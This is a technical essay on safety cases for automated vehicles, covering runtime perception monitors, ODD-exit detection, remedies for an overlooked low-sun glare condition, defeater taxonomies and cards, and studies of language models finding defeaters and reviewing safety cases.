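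When the SPI for A1 shows a violation, G2 and G1 lose their support. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) states that a vehicle in service should never have an invalid safety argument, so the company would have to restrict or stop the shuttles until it had repaired the case. A stricter threshold can give advance warning of gradual changes, such as a lens becoming cloudy, but not of an omitted condition, because the argument was already unsound on the first day of service.

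### The cone-detection simulation

Runtime monitors typically report only whether a vehicle has violated a limit, according to the CUBICS paper. At the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems in Munich, Herd and Heinemann simulated a more gradual method, which uses Subjective Logic to update confidence in a claim while the vehicle drives. They tested it on their traffic-cone detector, which had a recall of 95.66 per cent before the simulated drives (2,334 cones found and 106 missed). The monitor works as follows:

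1. In each frame, it divides the number of cones missed within a set distance by the number present.
2. If the detector missed at least half of them, the frame counts as a violation.
3. After ten frames, it converts the numbers of good frames and violations into belief, disbelief and uncertainty about the SPI.
4. It adds these results to the earlier evidence for the claim, then moves some of the belief in the claim into disbelief, in proportion to the disbelief in the SPI.

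The following figures illustrate step 4, assuming that the share of belief moved equals the disbelief in the SPI.

| | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| After ten good frames | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Or after ten frames with three violations | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.03 |

Without the extra penalty, the three violations would have reduced belief only to 0.87. Herd and Heinemann departed from ordinary Bayesian updating because they wanted every violation to have an immediate effect. If the monitor started from the original 2,440 cones, adding three violations without the penalty would hardly change the belief.

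Confidence can return quickly, however. In the illustration, 15 windows of ten good frames would bring belief back to 0.90. At ten frames a second, that takes 15 seconds of driving, so belief can recover before anyone has found out why the detector failed. A safety manager should therefore keep the violation open until someone has investigated it, whatever the current belief.

In one simulated scene, the detector missed several cones, probably because they blocked one another from view. Belief in the claim fell at once and recovered slowly. By the end of the drive, both uncertainty and belief were lower. In a drive without violations, belief rose gradually, while a short night drive left some uncertainty because it supplied little evidence. The method behaved as its designers intended, but the scenes don't show how well its confidence predicts later failures.

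The threshold makes this monitor lenient. A detector that missed four cones out of ten in every frame would never cause a violation, even though its recall would have fallen from 96 to 60 per cent. Frames without cones also count as good, so driving along an empty road raises confidence in the detector. The developers could correct this by leaving those frames out.

Herd and Heinemann assume that successive windows are independent. But on a real road, the same cone might stay in view for several windows, so a single awkwardly placed cone could count as several failures, or an easy one as several successes. They plan to model this dependence in later work.

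The simulator also provides the location of every cone, which a vehicle on the road doesn't have. If the vehicle used its own detections as the list of cones, a frame in which it missed every cone would appear to contain none. The monitor would count that frame as good, and the failure would increase confidence in the detector.

### Detecting the edge of the ODD

Some monitors check the driving conditions instead of counting mistakes. An ODD-exit monitor, which the shuttle in the cloudburst needed, compares measurements such as rainfall with the limits in the ODD. When the vehicle crosses a limit, or is about to, the monitor starts a fallback, usually a minimal-risk manoeuvre that stops the vehicle in a reasonably safe place.

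From 40 km/h, the shuttle needs about 3.3 seconds and 21 metres to stop, including processing time. If the monitor takes another two seconds to confirm that conditions have changed, the shuttle travels a further 22 metres. Heavy rain may build up slowly enough to allow this delay. But if the shuttle turns a corner into low sun, the camera may lose its view immediately, and the shuttle would travel all 43 metres with only the lidar working properly.

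A stopped shuttle can also block the road, and rain that fluctuates around the limit could make it stop and start repeatedly. Setting a lower rain limit for restarting than for stopping would reduce the repeated stops. The safety argument also needs evidence that the fallback works, since the Waymo car in San Antonio recognised the flood water and still drove in.

### Linking uncertainty to the weather

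Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, of the German research institute fortiss, proposed a way to decide which conditions a monitor should watch and how much each should lower confidence (*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, 2025). Their example is a self-parking car.

They first list the conditions each of the car's abilities depends on. Detecting an obstacle, for instance, depends on weather, lighting and the angle of the sun. They then use a fault tree to trace the causes of a hazard, such as failing to detect an object. This gives them measurable conditions with limits, such as less than 0.25 centimetres of rain an hour for "light rain".

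The fault tree becomes a Bayesian network, a diagram of events whose probabilities depend on one another. Experts estimate the probabilities, and engineers can refine them with data. The network also includes how well the training data cover the relevant scenarios and how uncertain the detector is. The software measures this uncertainty by running the detector repeatedly with random parts of its neural network switched off and checking how much the outputs vary. While driving, the car enters the current conditions into the Bayesian network and gets a confidence value.

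With this hazard analysis, the shuttle company would have put the sun on its list. It could still have missed the glare from wet roads, because Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance list a wet surface as a condition that affects braking, not detection.

They also used simulated drives to learn more exact ODD limits, with strange results. In otherwise identical conditions, the rules exclude a car at 50 km/h from the ODD but admit one at 60 km/h, unless the rain is very heavy. Another pair of rules admits a fast car in very heavy rain when visibility is below about 2.6 kilometres but excludes it when visibility is better. The learning method may have picked up coincidences in the simulated drives. Engineers should treat such limits as suggestions until they can explain them.

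For the demonstration, a script changed the weather in a driving simulator while the network calculated a confidence value from the weather, the type of road and the car's speed. The demonstration shows that the calculation can run during a drive, but Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance report no accuracy figures and no comparison between confidence and missed pedestrians. To rely on the confidence value, the shuttle company would need to check that its detector misses more people when the value is low.

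### When the monitor shares the detector's weakness

A monitor that relies on the same perception as the driving software can't reliably detect perception failures. If glare hides a pedestrian, the detector may report an empty road, and the missed pedestrian has no confidence score that could signal a problem. A monitor also checks only for conditions that someone has specified, unless it looks for unfamiliar data in general.

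NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes a likely real example, Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which relies only on cameras and, unlike the shuttle, has a human driver it can warn. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system's software for detecting poor visibility missed common conditions that impaired the view, or warned the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, in each of which the system also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla concluded that a later update might have affected three of the nine crashes under investigation.

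A camera can sometimes detect its own problems, because it is easier to notice that half an image is white than to find a person in the white half. But the monitor needs to work when the detector fails. Suppose that 10,000 of a million encounters happen in low sun on wet roads, and that the detector misses the person in 100 of those. If a monitor recognised the glare in 90 per cent of the 10,000 and its failures were unrelated to the detector's, it would fail to recognise the glare in 10 of the 100 misses. If the worst glare caused both to fail, so that the monitor recognised only half of the cases with a miss, that number would rise to 50, although the monitor could still recognise the glare in about 90 per cent of the 10,000 encounters.

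### Four possible remedies

**Independent sensors.** Lidar supplies its own light, so it may detect a pedestrian whom glare hides from the camera. The shuttle then brakes and logs the disagreement between its sensors. If disagreements became more frequent on sunny evenings, staff could discover the problem before anyone was hurt. But the log would not include pedestrians whom both sensors missed, so it would omit the cases in which the shuttle fails to brake.

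The benefit of a third sensor depends on the conditions. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the methods behind BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. In one illustration, a car brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. The sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 people respectively in 1,000 encounters. Assuming independent errors, Werling and colleagues estimate that the car would fail to react in about 1.1 of 100,000 encounters. If low sun blinded the sensor that had missed nobody, both of the others would have to detect the pedestrian, and the failure rate would rise to about 1 in 200 by the same calculation.

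**Maps and weather data** are the best remedy for low sun, because software can calculate the sun's position from the time and place. A map supplies the direction of the street, and a rain gauge shows whether it has rained recently. The shuttle could therefore slow down before it turned into the glare. It would sometimes slow needlessly, when clouds or tall buildings blocked the sun. This remedy doesn't rely on the camera, so it doesn't share the camera's weakness, but somebody still has to think of low sun on wet roads and write the rule.

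A **novelty detector**, such as SMIRK's "safety cage", checks whether the current image resembles the training data, so it can flag conditions that nobody defined in advance. If the training images included no low sun, the shuttle's novelty detector might flag the glare as unfamiliar. But the image could look familiar if the training data included plenty of low sun on empty streets, even though the pedestrian detector had never been trained to find people in those conditions. The novelty detector also has to ignore harmless changes such as a new poster. With one false alarm in every 1,000 frames, at ten frames a second, it would raise a false alarm about every 100 seconds. Waiting for several unusual frames in a row would reduce the alarms but delay the response.

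Reviewing logs after a drive can uncover conditions that nobody had listed, though too late to help on that drive. A pedestrian who is invisible at 21 metres may appear clearly at 10 metres, and a reviewer can then find that person in the earlier frames. A rear-facing camera might also show the pedestrian from the other side, with the sun behind the camera. Reviewers need to watch randomly chosen drives, because clips selected for hard braking will not include a pedestrian for whom the shuttle never braked.

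Log review also depends on good records. According to NHTSA, Tesla said limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. In October 2026 a Tesla entered a closed motorway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car. The driver said he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) reported that investigators had not confirmed this and that the car's logs could show what the system was doing.

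For the shuttle, it would be sensible to combine a rule based on the sun and recent rain with random log reviews to look for other omitted conditions.

### Choosing a repair

Once the company knows about the glare, it can change the vehicle, the ODD or the argument.

| Repair | Example for the shuttle | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Shrink the ODD | Stop service when the sun is low and the road is wet. | The shuttle must recognise the condition. |
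| Change the system | Add radar, or slow down in glare. | The change needs its own evidence. |
| Gather evidence | Record 300 encounters in glare. | The results may confirm the fault. |
| Rewrite the claim | Allow 2 misses in 10,000. | Pedestrians are no safer. |
| Accept residual risk | Keep running and explain why. | The company needs to know how large the risk is. |

Shrinking the ODD is the quickest repair, but it is rarely perfect. If the new rule removes 90 per cent of the encounters in low sun on wet roads, the miss rate in the remaining service falls from about 2 to 1.1 in 10,000, which still exceeds the limit in A1. In an example from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the safety case excludes two of ten categories of driving conditions and leaves their results out of the calculation. The calculated misperception rate for the other eight is still about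 23 per cent, and a human expert has to review whether the remaining safety margin is acceptable.

Changing the system can preserve more of the service. In an illustrative BMW example, the estimated injury rate when a car cuts in from the next lane is about ten times too high. Werling and colleagues reject a lower speed limit for the whole system because drivers could then seldom use the system. They also reject faster reactions to sensor signals, which would cause more false braking. Fleet data show that the danger comes from slow traffic in the next lane, so the team limits how much faster the car may drive than that traffic. Similarly, the shuttle could slow to 20 km/h only when the sun is low and the road is wet. Its stopping distance would fall from 21 to about 7 metres, but the company would have to test whether the camera can detect people at that distance.

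Collecting more evidence helps when the uncertainty is larger than the known risk. Werling and colleagues replace cautious assumptions with data where those assumptions add most to the estimated risk, but they warn that new data sometimes raise the estimate. The company should therefore restrict the service or keep a safety driver on board while it collects data from the 300 encounters.

The company can legitimately rewrite a claim if the original was stricter than safety required or used an unclear word such as "dry". If it changes A1 to match the measured miss rate, it must also show that G1 is still true at that rate. Accepting the risk requires the same argument and an estimate of how often the condition occurs, so it should usually be the last option for a newly discovered fault.

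### Practice in 2025 and 2026

According to UN News, the UN rules adopted in June 2026 require manufacturers to run an audited safety management system throughout the life of a driving system, and to monitor and report the driving system's performance after deployment. S&P Global reports that vehicles must also carry data recorders. The UN working group may still amend the provisions on in-service monitoring, data storage and the safety case, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

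There is more agreement on the duty to look for unknown conditions than on how to find them. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) lists detecting unknown scenarios in daily operation as one aim of monitoring, but leaves the method to CERTAIN, a European research project that runs until 2028. The literature review *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes tools that connect monitoring to certification, so that a change in operating conditions triggers new evidence and a new safety evaluation.

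Zoox, which makes driverless taxis, has introduced a "robot monitor" to assess the overall health of a vehicle's hardware and software, according to *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (2026). Health monitoring is useful when a camera breaks, but it may not help when a working camera faces the sun.

Werling and colleagues give the example of a team that examines every minimal-risk manoeuvre in the customer fleet around the clock. If unexpected incidents cluster in one area, preset criteria determine when the company must switch the system off there. They also report that BMW's system is performing within expected norms. The manoeuvres show where cars detected a problem, so the team would need other data to find undetected hazards.

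In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (July 2026), NHTSA required Tesla to describe which reduced-visibility conditions its system can't recognise. It also asked how long the system takes to recognise the other conditions and alert the driver, and how far away it can detect and classify objects in fog, smoke and glare. If Tesla has no such measurements, it must explain how it expects performance to differ from clear conditions and why.

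## Studies of how reviewers and language models find these defeaters

NHTSA sent Tesla its questions about fog and glare after nine crashes. A reviewer could ask a company similar questions while its safety case is still a draft, but safety cases are hard to review well. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work on the reasons. The safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers who have to search for the argument may mainly check how it is presented. Safety case authors also tend to assume that reviewers know the system's context as well as they do, so they may leave out operating conditions that their team takes for granted.

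### What practitioners use and doubt

Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 people for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* The interviewees had worked on real assurance cases for an average of 16 years. Sixteen had reviewed cases, and nine had worked on cases for the car industry.

All 19 participants had relied on review by colleagues or independent reviewers. Twelve had used defeaters, and nine had used checklists, often based on standards such as UL 4600. Only five described checking step by step whether an argument's smaller claims support the larger one, which is how a reviewer would notice that the shuttle's recorded drives include no rainy nights. One participant thought that people trust peer review too much.

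The most striking evidence for searching for defeaters came from a participant whose company had written a safety case for every release of its product. When the team first looked for reasons to doubt its own arguments, it found about 25 problems it had never noticed, about 12 of them hard to fix. This is one person's recollection, and another ordinary review might have found some of the same problems.

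People who used defeaters didn't know when to stop looking for them. Engineers have criteria for deciding when other safety analyses are complete, but a search for defeaters is open-ended. Some people also hesitated to leave resolved defeaters in the finished case, because readers who don't know the method might mistake them for unsolved problems.

Thirteen of the 19 participants had a negative opinion of numerical confidence methods, and only two had used one on a real system. One participant expected that a regulator who heard "86% confidence" would immediately ask how the company had proved it. Fourteen used the results of confidence assessments to communicate with others, such as managers, but only six used them to support a decision to put a system into service.

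Diemert and colleagues recruited participants through their own professional networks, so defeaters may be less common in the industry as a whole. None of the categories they used to sort the answers concerned operating conditions or perception.

### Seven categories of defeater

A list of the kinds of defeater would at least give reviewers a starting point. Gohar and colleagues searched papers from 2004 to 2024 for published safety arguments that included defeaters. Many papers contained part of a safety case but no defeaters, which left six arguments from ten papers, including the team's own work on small drones. Two of the researchers independently labelled every defeater and then grouped the labels into seven categories. The shuttle examples below are invented.

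| Category | What is wrong | Example for the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Logical fallacy | The reasoning is faulty. | "It works on dry nights, so it works on rainy ones." |
| Contextual | Conditions, equipment or people differ from what the authors assumed. | Low sun on a wet road hides a pedestrian. |
| Evidence validity | The evidence is incomplete or unreliable. | The recorded drives include no low sun. |
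| Requirements | A requirement is missing, wrong, vague, outdated or inconsistent. | C1 omits the sun, and "dry" has two meanings. |
| Structural | The design lacks redundancy, or one fault affects several parts. | Camera and lidar miss the same person. |
| Adversarial | Somebody attacks the system. | A vandal tapes over the camera. |
| Uncertainty | Knowledge is missing, or chance plays a part. | Something nobody has thought of confuses the detector. |

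Low sun fits at least four of these categories. It is a missing requirement in C1, an environmental factor on the road, a gap in the recorded drives and, until somebody thinks of it, an "unknown unknown", which Gohar and colleagues place under uncertainty. Their examples also put wind in several categories. Wind stronger than expected is a contextual defeater, tests without turbulent wind are an evidence defeater, random turbulence comes under uncertainty, and forgetting about gusts is a logical fallacy.

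Gohar and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap. This mostly helps reviewers, because someone who misses the sun while reading the ODD may still notice it while checking the test conditions. But it also makes counts unreliable, since two reviewers could file the same fault under different headings and appear to have found two faults.

A false perception assumption is just as hard to classify. The shuttle company's belief that camera and lidar errors are independent (A2) is a structural problem if darkness affects both sensors. It is also an evidence problem, because staff never compared what the two sensors missed.

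Six arguments are a small basis for a general taxonomy, and the paper illustrates every category with small drones. The taxonomy also includes only defeaters that had already been published. Gohar and colleagues warn that its categories could reinforce known patterns and limit reviewers' creativity. The taxonomy is a plausible checklist, but they left user studies to future work and have not yet measured its effect on reviewers.

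### A card for a drone's sensors

Gohar's team at Iowa State University has also designed a form for describing a defeater once somebody has found it. For *Defeater Cards*, the team reviewed 46 papers and drew up 16 criteria for what to record, such as who found the defeater, where it applies and what limits its remedy has. The form groups these under six questions: what, why, who, when, where and how.

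The team noticed that several defeaters in the literature amount to "Unless it doesn't work." An engineer who reads this about the shuttle's camera would not know what to test. The "when" and "where" questions help because a reviewer must name a trigger and a place to answer them.

One of the team's two worked examples concerns the claim that a drone flying beyond its pilot's sight reliably identifies all nearby hazards in the air. The drone combines a camera, radar and the position signals that other aircraft broadcast. When another aircraft is partly hidden or the radar picks up clutter, the sensor readings conflict and the software alternates between "avoid" and "ignore". According to the card, this happened in 15 per cent of 100 test missions, and it delayed the drone's evasive manoeuvre by more than 1.5 seconds in two of eight test flights.

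Combining badly calibrated sensors can amplify the errors they share, but the safety argument was based on the assumption that several sensors are more reliable than one. The shuttle company made much the same mistake with A2.

The remedy on the card is to stop the camera from pointing too close to the sun. This answers only part of the defeater:

| Cause given on the card | Effect of keeping the camera away from the sun |
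|---|---|
| Glare near the horizon | Reduces it, but the camera no longer watches that part of the sky |
| Partial cloud cover | None evident |
| A partly hidden aircraft | None |
| Radar clutter | None |
| Badly calibrated sensors | None |

The remedy may even make detection worse for an aircraft that approaches from the direction of the sun, since the drone would then have to rely on radar and broadcast signals. The evidence is also weak. The card cites consistent results over 50 flights in changing light and good agreement with manual labels, but it doesn't compare how often the drone misses aircraft with and without the remedy. A better answer would include a calibration check before take-off and a rule that the drone keeps avoiding a possible hazard until its sensors agree that nothing is there.

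To its credit, the team marked the defeater as open and listed missed aircraft among the remaining risks. The form also makes the mismatch easy to spot, because the trigger and the remedy are on the same page. But the team presents the card as a demonstration of the form and doesn't comment on the mismatch. It also calls the challenged claim G1.2 in the text and C3.2 on the card, which matters because the document is meant to improve traceability. Someone still has to check that the answers on a completed card are consistent with each other.

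### A card for the shuttle

A short card for the shuttle's low-sun defeater might look like this:

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What? | "Unless low sun on a wet road hides a pedestrian from the camera." Challenges the completeness of C1, and also A1 and G2. Status: open. |
| Why? | C1 omits the condition, and the recorded drives contain no examples of it. A miss could kill someone. |
| Who? | An outside reviewer raised it. A perception engineer and a test engineer are investigating. |
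| When? | The sun is less than 15 degrees above the horizon, and it has rained in the past hour. |
| Where? | Camera and detector, on streets that run towards the sun. |
| How? | Slow to 20 km/h, using the sun's calculated position, a map and a rain gauge. Record 300 encounters in glare. Remaining risk: roads that are wet for other reasons. |

This remedy matches the trigger better than the drone's does, but the defeater must stay open until the company tests the detector in glare at the shorter stopping distance. The company also assumes that one rain gauge represents every street on the route, and it can record that assumption in the "why" section of the full form.

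### Selective listing

A company decides for itself which defeaters get a card. *Defeater Cards* warns of "defeater hacking", in which a team omits, misclassifies or selectively includes defeaters to make its case look stronger. Suppose the shuttle company has resolved six of seven defeaters, all except low sun. It then adds and resolves 13 trivial ones, such as "Unless somebody forgets to charge the battery". The count that Goodenough and colleagues use rises from 6|7 to 19|20, even though the shuttle is no safer for pedestrians.

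Some practitioners interviewed by Diemert and colleagues found it hard to decide whether to write a point as a claim or as a defeater, because a small change of wording turns one into the other. A case can therefore fill up with defeaters that never reflected a serious doubt, even when nobody is being dishonest.

Gohar's team suggests formal completeness criteria, outside assessors, and software that extracts defeaters from logs and past failures. Logs are probably the most practical place to start, because an assessor can check that each recorded incident has a card without having to trust the company's choice. For a shuttle that has never been in service, the assessor would have to use other operators' recalls and crash reports.

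### Known defeaters and new ones

Language models can write long lists of defeaters in seconds. Researchers can score a model on known defeaters by comparing its output with a list from experts, but people have to judge whether each new defeater it proposes is valid.

*CoDefeater* (Gohar and Lutz, 2024) reported initial results for both tasks on two systems. The models found known defeaters and proposed feasible ones that the analysts had not foreseen. Success on known defeaters can overstate a model's ability, because published safety cases may have been in its training data.

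In the same year, a team led from the University of Toronto developed AI-supported eliminative argumentation. *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) summarises the results. The team wanted each defeater to specify what is wrong, where in the argument, and why it matters. One good defeater, for a cruise control system, was that the test objectives left out incorrect sensor inputs. A useless one was that some unconsidered factor might exist somewhere in the case.

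Three reviewers assessed 171 generated defeaters. About 52 per cent were concrete on all three points, and about 5 per cent had irreparable errors, such as complete irrelevance. Eight practitioners used the method while working on safety cases and adopted about 32 per cent of the model's suggestions. They found it especially useful as a check after their own first pass. The research team included staff of Critical Systems Labs, which has since added the method to its assurance software, so independent replication would be valuable.

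In the user study, only people found about 23 per cent of the defeaters, and only the model found about 30 per cent. If these are shares of one combined list, both found the other 47 per cent. Capture-recapture, the method biologists use to count fish in a lake, gives a rough estimate of how many both missed. For every 100 defeaters on the list, the model found 77, and people found 47 of those, or 61 per cent. If people also found 61 per cent of all defeaters, the 70 they found imply a total of about 115, so about 15 would be missing from the list.

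The estimate requires people to finish their list before they see the model's. It also assumes that the two searches miss defeaters independently, as A2 assumes for sensors. A model learns from what people have written, so if engineers seldom write about low sun on wet roads, the reviewers and the model may both overlook it. The true number of missing defeaters would then be higher than 15.

Viger argues that generating defeaters is a relatively safe use of language models, because an invented defeater creates false doubt instead of false confidence. In his contrasting example, an engineer asks a model whether a car's automatic braking is safe at night, and the model says it is because of infrared sensors that the car doesn't have. If the engineer believed this, a false perception assumption would enter the safety case, whereas an invented defeater about the same sensors would only waste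 a few minutes. The argument is sound for a single defeater, but a team could still believe it had searched thoroughly because it had a long list, even if the list omitted a real defeater such as low sun. Yu and colleagues name overreliance on models as a risk.

*Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) explores whether software can take over the rating. It reuses data from Viger's team, starting with human raters, then checking how far they agree, and then adding an automated review. One of the defeaters concerns a particle accelerator at CERN. The safety argument relies entirely on one monitoring system to detect dangerous beam losses and assumes that it always responds in time. This is an assumption about sensing, like A1. Software can check that such a defeater has a "what", a "where" and a "why", but it would need facts about the accelerator to tell whether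 the doubt is justified. The defeater about the car's infrared sensors could pass the same check whether or not its doubt is justified.

### Models that review a whole safety case

Yu and colleagues tested four models on four assurance cases, using four review criteria from the GSN standard. They used three kinds of prompt and ran each combination five times, which produced 960 reviews. There were no reference answers, so one researcher rated every review from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The table gives the average ratings for the criterion that includes finding defeaters, when the prompt contained step-by-step instructions and an example.

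| Model | Informativeness | Coherence | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.10 | 2.15 | 3.00 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.20 | 2.30 | 3.15 |
| GPT-4o | 1.30 | 2.70 | 3.35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.20 | 2.35 | 3.55 |

All four models wrote detailed reviews, but the researcher found the reviews only moderately useful. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may well do better.

One case concerns trajectory prediction in Baidu Apollo, a Chinese automated driving system. DeepSeek-R1 detected that the same operational test logs supported two different goals. It generated the defeater that the logs may not cover both design and operational scenarios, in which case they may not sufficiently support either goal. In Pollock's terms this is an undercutting defeater, because it attacks the step from the evidence to the goals, though Yu and colleagues call it a rebuttal.

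The defeater is better than "Unless it doesn't work", because it identifies one piece of evidence and the two goals that depend on it. However, it doesn't name a missing condition, such as rain or darkness, and it would apply to almost any test log that supports two goals. The model was given only the text of the safety case, so an engineer would have to check the logs to find out which scenarios they contain.

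Yu and colleagues knew the right answer for one kind of fault, duplicate labels. Some of the safety cases used the same label for several elements, and the models consistently found at least half of these duplicates but sometimes missed others. In a case for a pain-relief pump, Gemini reported that two goals with the same label both lacked evidence, when only one did. Duplicate labels are clerical faults, so how well a model finds them is weak evidence of how well it would notice a missing driving condition.

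### Context and assumption elements

Yu and colleagues do not score the models separately on context or assumption elements. The closest criterion they score requires everything in the argument to be complete and unambiguous, including the meaning of each context element. With the same kind of prompt, the models' usefulness scores on this criterion ranged from 3.0 to 3.9, and each model's score was its worst or joint worst.

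The main reason was that the models raised objections about documents that were cited in the safety cases but not given to the models. This is a serious limitation for reviewing an ODD, because a context element is often just a reference to another document. If C1 read "See ODD specification, version 3", a model without the specification could flag that it was missing but couldn't detect that the specification omitted the sun. Yu and colleagues plan to give models more of this material in future work.

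Their prompts also described a GSN assumption as "accepted as true", which may make a model less likely to challenge A2. The shuttle company could instead prompt a model to describe, for each assumption, a situation on the route that would make it false. For A2, a good answer would be a person in dark, wet clothing at night.

### Whether structured search counters confirmation bias

Bloomfield and Rushby want a systematic, documented search for defeaters, and they intend several parts of their method to reduce confirmation bias at every step. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* describes writing a safety case as motivated reasoning, because developers try to build the strongest argument for safety they can. It concludes that developers need opponents who examine the case to find gaps.

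On that view, a form is not enough if the shuttle's own developers fill it in, since they still want the shuttle approved. The available studies don't settle the matter. The team that found 25 new problems had changed its method but had also looked at its safety case again, so either could explain the result. In Viger's study, the model found defeaters that people had missed, but those people may have lacked time or knowledge rather than been biased. Only five of the 19 practitioners mentioned avoiding confirmation bias as a use of confidence assessment.

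To test the claim directly, researchers could plant known faults in a safety case, such as an ODD that omits low sun and a false assumption about two sensors, and randomly assign reviewers to an ordinary or a structured review. If 30 per cent of the ordinary reviewers and 60 per cent of the structured ones would find a given fault, the researchers would need about 42 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. That is more than four times as many people as Diemert and colleagues interviewed. To measure bias as well, the researchers could pay half of each group a bonus if the case passed, and check whether the structured method reduced the effect of the bonus.

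Researchers can plant only faults they have already thought of, a limit that real failures don't have. They could show a reconstruction of Waymo's safety argument, as it stood before its vehicles collided with gates and chains, to reviewers who had never heard of the collisions, and count how many asked about thin obstacles. To test a language model this way, they would have to choose a recall that happened after its training ended, because otherwise the answer might be in its training data.
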